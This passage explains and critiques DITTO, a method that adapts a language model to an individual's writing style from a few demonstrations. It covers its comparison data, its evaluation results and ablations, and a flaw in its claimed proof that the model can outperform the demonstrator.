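Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, rank a person's own texts above everything the model writes. Their method, DITTO, adapts a model to one person's style using fewer than ten examples. It fine-tunes the model on the examples, samples new responses from it, trains it with DPO and repeats, keeping the responses from every round. Three kinds of comparison make up the training data:

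- 70% prefer the person's text to the current model's responses.
- 20% prefer the person's text to responses from earlier rounds.
- 10% prefer responses from later rounds to earlier ones.

Like D-REX, DITTO can generate as many comparisons as computing time allows. The last kind of comparison, like date-ranked T-REX, assumes that the model improves with training. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually did, but performance dipped by 3.4% in the second round and declined again after the sixth, probably because of overfitting.

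Tests of DITTO used emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 writers, with seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to the writer's real work. On average, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and supervised fine-tuning won 65%. When 16 people judged emails written for them, DITTO won 69% and supervised fine-tuning won 56%.

The method depends little on the ranking of rounds and much more on fresh examples of the model's current mistakes. On the emails and blog posts, the full method had a win rate of 70.1%. The rate fell to 68.1% without comparisons between rounds, to 63.6% without comparisons between the person's text and earlier responses, and to 57.3% when the model generated all its responses at the start.

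Shaikh and colleagues adapt Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper to argue that DITTO can surpass its demonstrator. Let $J$ be the highest achievable value of expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that achieves it. They prove that DITTO's policy $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrations, whose average reward is $J_{\mathcal D}$, if

$$J-J_{\mathcal D}\;>\;\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

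The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that the expected reward of any policy equals $J$ minus the right side. The condition therefore only restates that $\hat\pi$ earns more than the demonstrations, and gives no reason to expect that it will. The derivation of DITTO also assumes that the demonstrator's policy already has the highest possible expected reward, so no policy could exceed it.

The experiments do not test whether the model can outperform the demonstrator either, because they measure how closely it matches the author. Matching makes sense for writing style, since the model should learn the author's habits. In a task with right and wrong answers, however, the same ranking would place the person's mistakes above the model's attempts to correct them.
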